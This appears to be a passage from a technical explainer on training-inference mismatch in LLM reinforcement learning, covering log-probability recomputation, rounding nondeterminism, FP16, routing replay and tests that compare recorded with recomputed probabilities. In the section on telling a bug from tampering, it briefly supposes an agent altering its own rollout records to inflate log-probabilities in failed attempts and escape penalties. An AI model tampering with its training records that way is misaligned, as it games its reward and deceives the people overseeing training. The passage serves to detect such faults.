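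INTELLECT-2 recomputes log-probabilities with a newer policy than the one that sampled the tokens, so differences from the recorded values would combine the effects of staleness, numerical differences and recording errors. Plotting the difference in log-probability against the record's age would help separate staleness from the other two, because its effect should grow with age.

A team that wants a clean comparison has to keep old weights. Each version of INTELLECT-2's weights took up 62 GB, and its relay servers kept the last five versions, or about 310 GB, which is manageable for a storage server. The trainer would also have to group records by version and load each version in turn, which may be practical only for a sample of the records.

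Some trajectories contain tokens sampled from more than one version of the weights. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* describes an option that pauses unfinished answers, replaces the weights and then continues generating. vLLM's output format can list which version produced each span of tokens. In the calculator example, version 40 might have sampled the tool call at positions 6 to 9, and version 41 the answer at positions 13 and 14.

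The trainer could score each span with the version that sampled it, but each pass would also have to process everything before that span. As with trajectories split at broken prefixes, the work grows with the number of pieces, and three spans of equal length would take twice the work of a single pass over the whole trajectory. The result would still not be exact if the rollout engine had kept its cached results across the update. Version 41 would have sampled the answer using some internal results computed by version 40, and neither version alone would reproduce that probability.

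A single behavior policy is also hard to define for a whole batch. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems*, point out that two answers to the same prompt may start under different policy versions. The overall probability of a first token then depends on how often each version handled that prompt, which depends on the system's timing. They avoid this by giving each trajectory its own behavior policy. The average over trajectories remains unbiased, but the trainer needs each token's probability under the version that sampled it. For trajectories that mix versions, the recorded value is usually the only practical source of that probability.

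### How much the extra pass costs

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass takes about four. Training on a token therefore takes about six, and recomputing old-policy probabilities with an extra forward pass adds a third. If the trainer saves memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass, as in INTELLECT-2, training takes about eight and the extra pass adds a quarter.

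Consider an 8-billion-parameter model and a batch of 512 trajectories with 20,000 tokens each, or 10.24 million tokens:

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (1.024 \times 10^7) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations}.$$

On 64 GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second, this takes about 6.4 seconds, compared with 19.2 seconds for training on the same tokens. The calculation leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. In a typical model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, attention would add about a third at this length and bring the recomputation time to about 8.5 seconds.

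Measurements of a 7-billion-parameter language model agree well with the estimate of one-third. verl's *Recipe* for training that runs one step behind includes these timings for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Run | Whole step | Recomputation | Model update | Recomputation as share of step | Recomputation relative to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, with FSDP2 | 749 s | 88 s | 286 s | 12% | 31% |
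| One step behind, with Megatron | 566 s | 120 s | 347 s | 21% | 35% |

Recomputation takes a larger share of the step in the asynchronous run mainly because sampling happens in parallel and adds little to the step's length. verl-omni's *Rollout Correction for Diffusion Training (Experimental)* gives a similar figure of about 20%, but for diffusion models. Li also lists an overhead of 1% to 3% for rollout correction. This appears to cover the weights and filters, since it is far below the measured overhead of the forward pass.

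Skipping recomputation may save less time than its share of step time suggests. In verl's asynchronous run, sampling took 501 seconds and overlapped with 467 seconds of recomputation and updates. Without recomputation, the trainer would have finished sooner but then waited for the next batch, so the step could have been at most about 65 seconds (11%) shorter unless the team also moved GPUs from training to sampling.

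## Why recomputed and recorded probabilities differ, and how to narrow the gap

A trainer can load the right weights, context and sampling settings and still get log-probabilities that differ from the recorded ones. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with standard software and found that only 1.0% to 47.7% of recomputed values matched the recorded ones bit for bit. Most of the differences are tiny, but they can destabilize training and make it harder to tell a false record from a correct one.

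### How rounding makes two correct programs disagree

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. BF16, the 16-bit format that most language-model training uses, keeps about eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order of addition:

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

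On the left, BF16 cannot represent 257, so the sum rounds back to 256 both times. GPU programs usually keep running totals in 32 bits, which makes these errors much smaller, but they often round the result to 16 bits before the next operation. If two totals differ only in their last digits but lie on either side of a rounding boundary, the rounded results can differ by up to 0.8%. These differences accumulate over many layers.

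In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab concluded that results differ between runs primarily because server load, and therefore batch size, varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). It argued that the unpredictable order in which parallel GPU threads finish, which had been a common explanation, is rarely the main cause. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum discussion of the company's work, most kernels (GPU programs that each perform one operation) give identical results when they run twice on the same batch, but many add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. A rollout engine's batch changes constantly as answers start and finish, so the engine may not reproduce even its own recorded values.

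The trainer also processes tokens in different groups than the rollout engine does. In the calculator example, the rollout engine processes the five prompt tokens together and then generates the tool call one token at a time, while the trainer processes all 14 tokens at once. Xin and colleagues note that this difference changes how the attention kernel groups earlier tokens before adding their contributions.

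The number of GPUs can also change the result. Rollout engines often use tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across several GPUs and adds their partial results. One GPU might add four terms as $((a+b)+c)+d$, while two GPUs might add them as $(a+b)+(c+d)$. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter model the same competition problems and random seeds under 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count. The model produced 12 different outputs per problem on average.

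Mixture-of-experts models can turn a rounding error into a much larger change. Each expert layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Suppose the router selects two experts and the rollout engine computes scores of 2.000, 1.301 and 1.300 for experts A, B and C. If the trainer gets 1.300 for B and 1.301 for C, it uses A and C instead of A and B.

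Such flips are common. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to generate about 20 million tokens in SGLang, then ran those tokens through the same model in Megatron. About 10% of the routers chose different experts in Megatron, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

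### How large the gap is

The average log difference from the previous section gives the gap in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured gap of 0.0008 nats per token for standard vLLM in BF16 with a 7-billion-parameter dense model (one without experts). Ma and colleagues' estimates for SGLang and Megatron are similar, at 0.00064 for a dense model and 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model.

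For small differences, the KL divergence is about half the mean squared log difference. A value of 0.0008 therefore corresponds to a typical difference of $\sqrt{0.0016} = 0.04$, or about 4% of a token's probability, well within a clip range of 0.2. But the differences add up over a long answer. After 10,000 tokens, the expected log difference is 8, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole answer typically differ by a factor of thousands.

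How much mismatch is harmful depends on the training method. Yu, Wang and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from its own answers while a fixed teacher model scores every token. The advantage is

$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The 7-billion-parameter student trained for 200 steps under each of 17 rollout configurations. Some used 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, some used weights up to eight versions old, some added random noise to the weights, and two combined 8-bit numbers with old weights. The trainer stayed in BF16 and recomputed the student's log-probabilities. A run failed if the student's KL divergence from the teacher on held-out problems ended at least 20% above the standard run's and a statistical test confirmed the difference.

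| Rollout configuration | Mismatch, nats per token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard vLLM in BF16 | 0.0008 | Baseline |
| Weights up to eight versions old | 0.0028 | Passed |
| Highest mismatch that passed | 0.184 | Passed, within 0.5% of the baseline |
| Strong weight noise | 0.39 | Failed, about 23% worse |
| Low-precision numbers in every layer | 0.56–0.68 | Failed, 54–60% worse |

On-policy distillation thus tolerated more than 200 times the standard mismatch. In reinforcement learning on the same model, with a reward for correct answers and no mismatch correction, REINFORCE collapsed at about 12 times the standard mismatch and GRPO at about 60 times. However, the standard reinforcement learning runs had not measurably improved accuracy by step 100, so the comparison tests for collapse and provides little evidence about how mismatch affects successful learning.

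The difference probably comes partly from the advantage. In distillation, every token's advantage is 0 once the student matches the teacher, whichever engine sampled it. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer keeps its reward however good the model becomes, so tokens that the rollout engine samples too often keep getting extra reinforcement. Distillation avoids this only if the trainer computes the advantage from its own log-probabilities, because with the recorded ones, matching the teacher would no longer make the advantage 0.

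These limits do not transfer between models. A 1.5-billion-parameter student with a mismatch of 0.36 to 0.39 ended with a KL divergence more than five times that of the standard run. The number of bits also does not predict the mismatch well. With vLLM's 8-bit attention cache, keeping only the first layer's cache in BF16 reduced the 7-billion-parameter student's estimated mismatch from 0.52 to 0.0037.

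### Separating confidence from disagreement

An average hides how the gap varies from token to token. Let $p$ be a token's recomputed probability and $q$ its recorded one, so $k = p/q$ is the weight $w_t$ introduced earlier. This ratio combines how confident the model is with how much the two programs disagree. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with log-odds. The odds of a token are $p/(1-p)$, and the disagreement is the difference between the two log-odds:

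$$\varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Taking the exponential of both sides and multiplying by $1-p$ gives

$$(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon} = \frac{p(1-q)}{q} = k - p.$$

Adding $p$ and subtracting 1 then gives the identity

$$k - 1 = (1-p)\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1).$$

The factor $1-p$ shrinks the effect of any disagreement on a confident token:

| Recomputed probability $p$ | $k$ when $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | $k$ when $\varepsilon = 2$ | $k$ when $\varepsilon = -2$ |
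|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.34 | 7.26 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 1.17 | 4.19 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 1.003 | 1.06 | 0.99 |

The ratio has no upper limit, so its largest deviations are above 1. In one mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, tokens with $k$ above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the ratio's variance.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues measured $\varepsilon$ on a dense 14-billion-parameter model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model from the same family. vLLM and the trainer loaded identical weights in BF16.

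| Measurement | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | 12.4 million | 12.3 million |
| Standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Size of $\varepsilon$ at the 99.9th percentile | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Share of tokens with $\varepsilon$ beyond ±1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Largest $\varepsilon$ in either direction | 2.1 | 19.4 |

On the mixture-of-experts model, the typical size of $\varepsilon$ varied by a factor of only 1.8 between low-confidence and high-confidence tokens, while that of $\log k$ varied by a factor of about 320,000. The log-odds difference is therefore a much better measure of how unusual a disagreement is. Yu, Zhao and colleagues also use it to limit the correction weight, as discussed in a later section.

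The earlier storage error, which recorded −0.051 as −0.51, would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.5 if the trainer recomputed the original value. No token in the dense model's sample had an $\varepsilon$ that large. In the mixture-of-experts model, about one token in 1,000 had an $\varepsilon$ beyond ±2 even though the records were correct.

Routing explains part of the heavy tail. At positions where the two programs chose different experts in at least 7 of the 24 layers, the standard deviation of the differences between their normalized logits was 1.9 times as large as at positions where all choices agreed. But even where all choices agreed, it was three times the dense model's. Different expert choices at earlier positions may be responsible, since attention carries their effects to later tokens.

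### Making both programs add in the same order

Thinking Machines addressed the batch-size problem with batch-invariant kernels, which process each sequence in an order that does not depend on the rest of the batch. In matrix multiplication, for instance, one GPU core adds up all the products for its part of the output instead of sharing the sum with other cores. *QaRL* (2026) explains that a fixed order limits the parallel scheduling that makes GPUs fast. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on these kernels.

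Batch-invariant kernels do not remove the effect of tensor parallelism, so Zhang, Ding and colleagues arrange every sum as a fixed binary tree. Four parts always combine as $(a+b)+(c+d)$, whether one GPU holds all four or four GPUs hold one each. With vLLM on four GPUs and an FSDP trainer that did not split the matrices, every recorded probability matched its recomputed value exactly. In a GRPO test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school mathematics problems reached 0.73, compared with 0.68 for batch-invariant kernels alone and 0.60 for standard BF16.

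Xin and colleagues built Detent, a system that narrows the gap with less overhead. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the inference engine chooses among them according to the current batch. Before serving starts, Detent fixes the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch and tunes them for the expected workload. The trainer then uses the same kernels and choices. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, every recomputed log-probability matched the recorded one over 100 training steps. When SGLang's deterministic mode was paired with a trainer that used its own batch-invariant operations, only 9.9% to 63.9% of tokens matched. Making the inference engine and the trainer each batch-invariant is therefore not enough if they use different kernels.

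| Method | Measurement | Time relative to standard software |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels | One vLLM task, 42 seconds instead of 26, as reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* | 1.6× |
| Tree-shaped sums plus batch-invariant kernels | Response time of an 8-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | 1.22–1.63× |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, November 2026 | Time per output token for two larger models on four GPUs | 1.67–10.3× |
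| Detent, same tests | Time per output token | 1.04–1.17× |
| Detent in reinforcement learning | Rollout time per token, 8-billion-parameter model | 1.03× |
| Detent in reinforcement learning | Total time per token, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 1.18× |

The highest figures for the deterministic modes overstate the slowdown, because some came from servers that received requests faster than they could answer them. When each system ran within its own capacity, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases Xin and colleagues report.

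Exact matching also improved training in the 1.5-billion-parameter test. Training stayed stable through step 600 and the reward reached 0.843, whereas with standard BF16 software the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500.

Other systems control the batches and leave most kernels alone. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed size, so the kernels only have to give a request the same result at every position in the batch. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, generates tokens quickly, checks them with a fixed order of addition and redoes any that differ. A server can limit this extra work to selected requests, but that is less useful in reinforcement learning, where every rollout needs determinism. In Xin and colleagues' tests, LLM-42 took about four to five times as long as Detent when all requests had to be deterministic.

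Exact matching has reached production systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels that give bit-for-bit agreement across pre-training, post-training and inference, with minimal overhead. DeepSeek designed the two attention kernels it uses during generation to add numbers in the same order. RadixArk includes an exact-matching mode in Miles, and a later section covers VeXact, another engine with no mismatch.

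The main drawback of exact matching is reduced flexibility. Detent's results match only within one combination of hardware, software, model and settings, and keeping them identical when tensor parallelism changes also requires kernels like those of Zhang, Ding and colleagues. Exact matching also cannot close a gap that the developer creates on purpose by sampling with 8-bit numbers or old weights.

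### Using FP16 instead of BF16

A simpler remedy is to make rounding errors smaller by using FP16 instead of BF16. Both formats use 16 bits. BF16 has 8 bits for the exponent, which sets the range, and 7 for the fraction, which sets the precision, while FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so FP16 is eight times as precise.

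Qi, Liu and colleagues found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) that using FP16 in both programs made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could initially solve 20% to 80% of the time. With BF16, GRPO reached 73% training accuracy in one framework and 84% in another before collapsing. With FP16, training accuracy approached 100%.

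This change did not slow training, but FP16 has a smaller range. Its largest number is about 65,500, compared with $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ for BF16. Small gradients can round to zero, so the trainer multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divides the gradients by it afterwards. Training frameworks already support this, but Qi and colleagues acknowledge that very large models might still exceed the range. They also tried 32-bit numbers in the rollout engine with a BF16 trainer. Training was stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long.

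The evidence that FP16 helps mixture-of-experts models is mixed. Qi and colleagues saw more stable training and higher accuracy when they used it with a 30-billion-parameter model. When Yu, Zhao and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics, FP16 raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by less than 0.3 percentage points over uncorrected BF16, within the variation between runs. FP16 makes expert flips less likely but does not eliminate them, and a single flip can change a probability substantially.

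### Replaying the recorded expert choices

Routing replay removes the flips directly. The rollout engine records which experts it used for each token in each layer, and the trainer uses the same ones. In Ma and colleagues' version, the trainer still computes its own router scores $s_i$ and uses them to weight the recorded experts:

$$g_i = \frac{I_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\, e^{s_j}},$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if the rollout engine chose expert $i$ and 0 otherwise. The router can therefore still learn how much weight to give each selected expert. If the trainer recomputes old-policy probabilities in a separate pass, it replays the choices there as well as in the training pass.

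Replay reduced the mismatch in the 30-billion-parameter model from 0.0015 to 0.00075 nats per token, close to the dense model's 0.00064, and made large disagreements about ten times rarer. Ma and colleagues then trained a fine-tuned version of this model with one update per batch. These are the best average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Best average score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
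| GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| GRPO with truncated mismatch correction | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| GRPO with routing replay | 71.8 | None in 180 steps |
| GRPO with both | 70.1 | None in 180 steps |

Replay also raised the success rate on a software engineering benchmark from 31.8% to 38.6%. It slowed training by 3.45% and used up to 2.5 GB more ordinary memory per machine. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses one expert per layer for each token. The report says that, among changes specific to mixture-of-experts models, replay is the most important for stable reinforcement learning.

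However, replay adds a field to the rollout record for the expert choices. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that Ma and colleagues used, selects 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 choices per token. At one byte per choice, the 50,000-token record from the hashing section would grow from 450 KB to almost 20 MB. Hashing it at 1 GB per second would still take about 20 milliseconds.

With replay, the trainer also has to rely on the recorded expert choices. If one is wrong, the trainer sends the token through an expert that the rollout engine did not use, which changes the recomputed log-probabilities and can direct the gradient to the wrong expert. Later tokens are affected too, because their computation uses the altered results. Even recompute-only training therefore depends on more of the record than the tokens. This also makes comparing recorded and recomputed log-probabilities a less independent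 test, since both depend on data from the rollout engine.

The tag on each turn should therefore cover the expert choices. The trainer still computes scores for all the experts during replay, so it can count how often its own top choices differ from the recorded ones. Ma and colleagues' 10% is a rough upper guide to how often they should differ for a genuine record, because replay should make the inputs to later layers agree more closely. This count could reveal that a record came from the wrong weights, but it would probably miss a few altered choices between experts with similar scores.

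Exact matching doesn't need the extra field, because the trainer's router makes the same choices by itself. Xin and colleagues tested this with 512 rollouts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the recomputed log-probabilities matched the recorded ones bit for bit in all of them.

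## Comparing recorded with recomputed probabilities to find altered records

If the rollout engine and the trainer agree bit for bit, any difference between a recorded and a recomputed log-probability indicates a fault. In most systems they still don't agree exactly, so a difference indicates a fault only if it is larger than rounding and expert flips would explain.

Watching the reward is a poor substitute for this test. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, altered observations, actions, rewards and episode ends as they passed between simulated control tasks and a trainer. When they changed up to 10% of the values, a threshold on reward improvement flagged at most 10% of runs, and a comparison with ten fault-free runs flagged at most 21%. Comparing logs from the two sides step by step found the fault in all 585 faulty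 runs where they tried it, with no false alarms. The experiments used tasks such as swinging up a pendulum, not language models, but they show that a reward curve can look normal despite this much corruption.

Two logs of the same value should match exactly, so comparing them needs no allowance for rounding. Comparing a log with recomputed values is less precise, but it can also find values that were already wrong when the rollout engine logged them.

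### The mean, the maximum and the share beyond a limit

For each token with a loss mask of 1, let $d_t$ be the recorded log-probability minus the recomputed one. A trajectory with $N$ such tokens has three useful statistics:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t m_t d_t, \qquad d_{\max} = \max_{t:\,m_t=1} |d_t|, \qquad F_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t m_t\,\mathbf{1}\big[|d_t| > c\big].$$

The mean $\bar d$ is best at detecting small errors that push many tokens in the same direction, such as a wrong temperature. The maximum $d_{\max}$ reveals a single large error. The share $F_c$ of tokens whose difference exceeds a limit $c$ can reveal moderate errors that cancel out in the mean.

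In the calculator example, with six model tokens and no rounding differences, five errors would have these effects:

| Error | Mean | Maximum | Tokens beyond 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every recorded value is 0.05 too low | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 of 6 |
| The value at position 9 changes from −0.051 to −0.51 | −0.08 | 0.46 | 1 of 6 |
| All values move one place, and the first moves to the end | 0.00 | 0.68 | 4 of 6 |
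| "17×23" becomes "17×28", which has a probability of 0.02 | 0.61 | 3.69 | 1 of 6 |
| The tool result becomes 319, so "391" has a probability of 0.01 | 0.68 | 4.09 | 1 of 6 |

The last two rows leave out any effect on other tokens. They show that the comparison can expose a changed token ID, even though the trainer cannot recover the original, but only if the change makes some token much less likely. A false token about as likely as the real one could go undetected, and a changed reward affects none of the three statistics.

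Training libraries already calculate similar values. Li describes settings in verl that discard a sequence based on its mean or largest difference. One example configuration discards a sequence if half the squared log difference exceeds 2.5 at any token, meaning the two probabilities differ by a factor of more than about 9.4. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* uses the average of $e^{|d_t|}$, which is 1 when all values match. For the record whose values moved one place, this average would be 1.55, even though the mean difference is 0.

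### Why log-odds give a steadier scale

A log difference of 0.1 is ordinary for an uncertain token and very unusual for a nearly certain one:

| Recomputed probability | Recorded probability | Difference in log-probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.40 |

In the dense model that Yu, Zhao and colleagues measured, the recorded and recomputed log-odds differed by more than 0.165 for 5% of unaltered tokens, so the change from 0.30 to 0.27 would not stand out. The change from 0.99 to 0.90 would exceed the largest difference among that model's unaltered tokens.

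The model's confidence in a token has little effect on the log-odds difference. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that the effect was even smaller when they used only the mixture-of-experts tokens with a probability of at most 99.5%. The typical log-odds difference varied by a factor of 1.3 across confidence levels, compared with 115 for the log-probability difference. A single limit on the log-odds difference can therefore work for nearly all tokens.

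The log-odds scale fails very close to certainty. If a stored probability rounds to 1, its log-odds are infinite, which happened for 3.7% of the dense model's tokens. In their correction method, Yu, Zhao and colleagues keep $1-p$ at or above 0.005, roughly the resolution of the stored values. A test with the same floor would ignore differences between 0.995 and 1, which barely change the PPO ratio, but would still flag a token with a recorded probability of 0.60 and a recomputed probability near 1.

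Mixture-of-experts models need wider limits because expert flips produce large honest differences:

| Log-odds difference, in size | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.165 | 0.599 |
| 99th percentile | 0.336 | 1.055 |
| Expected tokens beyond 1 in a 4,000-token trajectory | 1 | 45 |
| Expected tokens beyond 2 in a 4,000-token trajectory | almost none | 4 |

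Suppose someone alters the recorded log-probabilities of 20 of the 4,000 tokens by more than 1. The dense model's count rises from about 1 to 21, which is unmistakable. The mixture-of-experts model's count rises from 45 to 65, an increase of about three standard deviations if the outliers among unaltered tokens are independent. Raising the limit to 2 would reduce the mixture-of-experts model's count without alterations to 4, but the test would miss alterations between 1 and 2.

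### Setting the limits from trusted trajectories

The limits should come from measurements of the system's own honest records:

1. Choose one combination of model, rollout hardware, software and number format.
2. Collect trajectories from workers that run no untrusted code, and confirm that the rollout engine and the trainer loaded the same weights.
3. Recompute the log-probabilities and calculate the statistics for each trajectory.
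4. Group the trajectories by length, because the mean varies more in short ones and the maximum tends to be larger in long ones.
5. Choose a false-alarm rate and use the matching quantile as the limit. For a rate of 1%, this is the 99th percentile for the maximum and the share, and the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles for the mean.
6. Test the limits on other trusted trajectories and on copies with deliberate errors.

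Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, calibrated a related test in this way, to check whether an inference provider was running the promised model. They measured how far each recorded token fell short, in logits, of the token that a trusted copy would have chosen with the same random numbers. The trusted copy ran in vLLM on an H200 GPU. These are the 99.9th percentiles of the scores:

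| How the tokens were generated | Dense 8-billion-parameter model | Mixture-of-experts model, 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same setup as the trusted copy | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Four H200 GPUs | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| One A100 GPU | 0.22 | 4.02 |
| Hugging Face's software on an H200 | 0.21 | 5.24 |
| 4-bit weights on an H200 (a deliberate error) | 3.11 | 3.07 |

For the dense model, one limit would suit every honest setup. For the mixture-of-experts model, honest tokens from an A100 scored worse on this measure than tokens from a 4-bit model on an H200, so each GPU type needs its own limit. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest sample for this model because the differences were about as large as those from an 8-bit attention cache, but a training team cannot leave out such differences if its own trainer causes them.

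The results also support using more than one statistic. In one test, a simulated bug made the sampler choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. The average score did not separate this bug from honest variation in the mixture-of-experts model. Averaging only the scores above the 99.99th percentile of honest scores separated them perfectly with batches of 10,000 tokens.

The right false-alarm rate depends on how many tests the trainer runs. With 512 trajectories per batch and three statistics, a rate of 1% for each statistic would flag up to 15 unaltered trajectories per batch. A rate of 0.01% would flag one about every six or seven batches, but only about one trajectory in a trusted sample of 10,000 would fall beyond that limit, too few to estimate the limit accurately. A practical compromise is to use the 1% limit to trigger a closer check and a much wider limit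 to exclude a record from training immediately.

Every new weight version can change the honest range, because training changes the model's confidence and, in a mixture-of-experts model, its routing. Running a fixed set of prompts through a trusted worker after each update would keep the limits current. With 64 trajectories of 4,000 tokens each, about 26 tokens would lie beyond the 99.99th percentile, enough for a rough token-level limit. Calculating the limits from recent training records would take less compute, but a fault that grows slowly could then widen them.

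Published limits are useful only as a starting point. NVIDIA considers a KL divergence below 0.001 acceptable, but Ma and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model had a divergence of 0.0015 with no altered records, so NVIDIA's limit would have flagged ordinary training.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose honest trajectories have a mean difference of 0.0008, as in the 7-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, and individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.03. The second number is an assumption for illustration. For 4,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the mean is

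$$\frac{0.03}{\sqrt{4000}} \approx 0.0005.$$

The last column shows what happens if correlation between tokens leaves only as much information as 1,000 independent ones:

| Change to the record | New mean | Standard errors from 0.0008 | With 1,000 effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uniform shift of 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| Twenty tokens, each 0.5 too high | 0.0033 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| One token, 0.5 too high | 0.0009 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

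The mean easily detects the uniform shift, even though each token's probability changes by only 0.4%. It also detects the twenty altered tokens if the tokens are independent. The single altered token has almost no effect on the mean.

Looking for the maximum difference would not reliably find that token either. If its true probability is 0.5, a recorded log-probability that is 0.5 too high gives a log-odds difference of about 1.5. Without any alteration, the log-odds difference exceeded 1 for about one token in every 4,000 with the dense model and 45 in every 4,000 with the mixture-of-experts model.

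Heavy tails also make the mean less reliable than it appears in the table. NVIDIA describes a rare token to which vLLM gave a log-probability of about −5 and the trainer about −15. This difference of 10 would raise the mean of a 4,000-token trajectory by 0.0025, as much as the twenty altered tokens do. Capping each difference at 0.5 before averaging would reduce the rare token's effect to about 0.0001 and leave the effect of the altered tokens unchanged.

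The result also depends on the assumed standard deviation. With 0.04, the rough estimate from the previous section, the uniform shift would be 6.6 standard errors from the honest mean, and the change to twenty tokens would be 4.0. For real decisions, the measured spread of trajectory means is safer than this formula because it already includes the correlations and the tails.

### Telling a bug from tampering

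The pattern across workers and tokens usually narrows down the cause:

| Where the differences appear | Likely causes | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| All workers, most tokens | Wrong temperature, raw log-probabilities, wrong weights in the trainer | Sampling settings and recent software changes |
| All workers, some tokens | Re-encoded text, a reapplied template, a rewritten history | Whether the differences start at turn boundaries |
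| One worker, most tokens | A failed weight transfer, or a provider serving a different model | Reload the weights and score the same tokens again |
| One worker, a few tokens | A memory or storage fault, or tampering | Tags, and the rollout engine's own copy |

A growing gap between recorded and recomputed probabilities during training suggests faulty weight updates. NVIDIA considers a steep rise in its error metric past 1% to 2% a cause for concern. Sharp spikes can come from a bug in the rollout engine or in the weight transfer.

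If a record with large differences still has a valid tag, the error arose before signing or in the trainer.

Tampering is more likely if the differences between recorded and recomputed log-probabilities depend on the reward. Under bypass, a recorded log-probability that is too high can remove the penalty from a token in a failed attempt. An agent altering records to avoid penalties would therefore inflate log-probabilities mainly in its failures, whereas a random storage fault would affect successes and failures alike. This pattern is only a clue, because failed attempts may also be longer or less confident, which could affect the differences without any tampering.

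Outside providers can produce large differences for innocent reasons. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services offering the same 8-billion-parameter model. Two of the three services with the largest differences used an older chat template with a different system prompt, which probably explained much of their differences.

### What to do with a failing record

The team should first quarantine a failing record by keeping it out of training and saving its original bytes, tags, worker ID and weight version. The team can then recompute the log-probabilities, sample the prompt again or drop the record.

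The trainer can safely use the recomputed values only if a valid tag or the rollout engine's own copy confirms the token IDs and the context. The size of the difference between the recorded and recomputed log-probabilities does not show whether the token or its recorded log-probability is wrong. If the token is wrong, replacing its log-probability would only hide the error.

Sampling the prompt again avoids this problem but requires another rollout. The new attempt should replace the old one regardless of its reward, and if the model has changed since the old attempt, the whole prompt group should be sampled again.

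Dropping records can bias the training data. Suppose one unaltered token in 100,000 exceeds the limit on the maximum log-probability difference. A 1,000-token trajectory then has a 1% chance of failing, and a 20,000-token trajectory has an 18% chance. If the limit is the same for all lengths, the trainer loses a much larger share of long answers than short ones. The limit also removes more trajectories with uncertain tokens, which may be the ones where the model samples a new approach.

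*nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, from NVIDIA's training library, describes a function that excludes sequences whose average error exceeds a limit and reports what percentage of them were correct. If half of all attempts succeed but 70% of the excluded ones do, the filter is biased because it removes successes disproportionately. With 100 excluded attempts, chance alone would typically move the percentage correct by about 5 points. Teams can also compare excluded attempts with all attempts by length, task and number of tool calls.

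Some methods remove data unevenly on purpose. SWIFT's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, a guide to another training library, describes an option from DeepSeek-V3.2 that drops a sequence only if its average log difference is too large and its advantage is negative. Dropping data this way is a choice about the training objective, which a later section discusses, and should not be an accidental side effect of filtering out corrupted records.

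### Using log-probabilities to verify a provider

Inference.net buys computing from independent GPU owners and uses log-probabilities to check which model they run. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes the company's system, in which the GPU owner returns the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. The company recomputes them at 10 random positions and pools each side's values across those positions. It then compares the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and accepts the owner if the p-value is at least 0.95.

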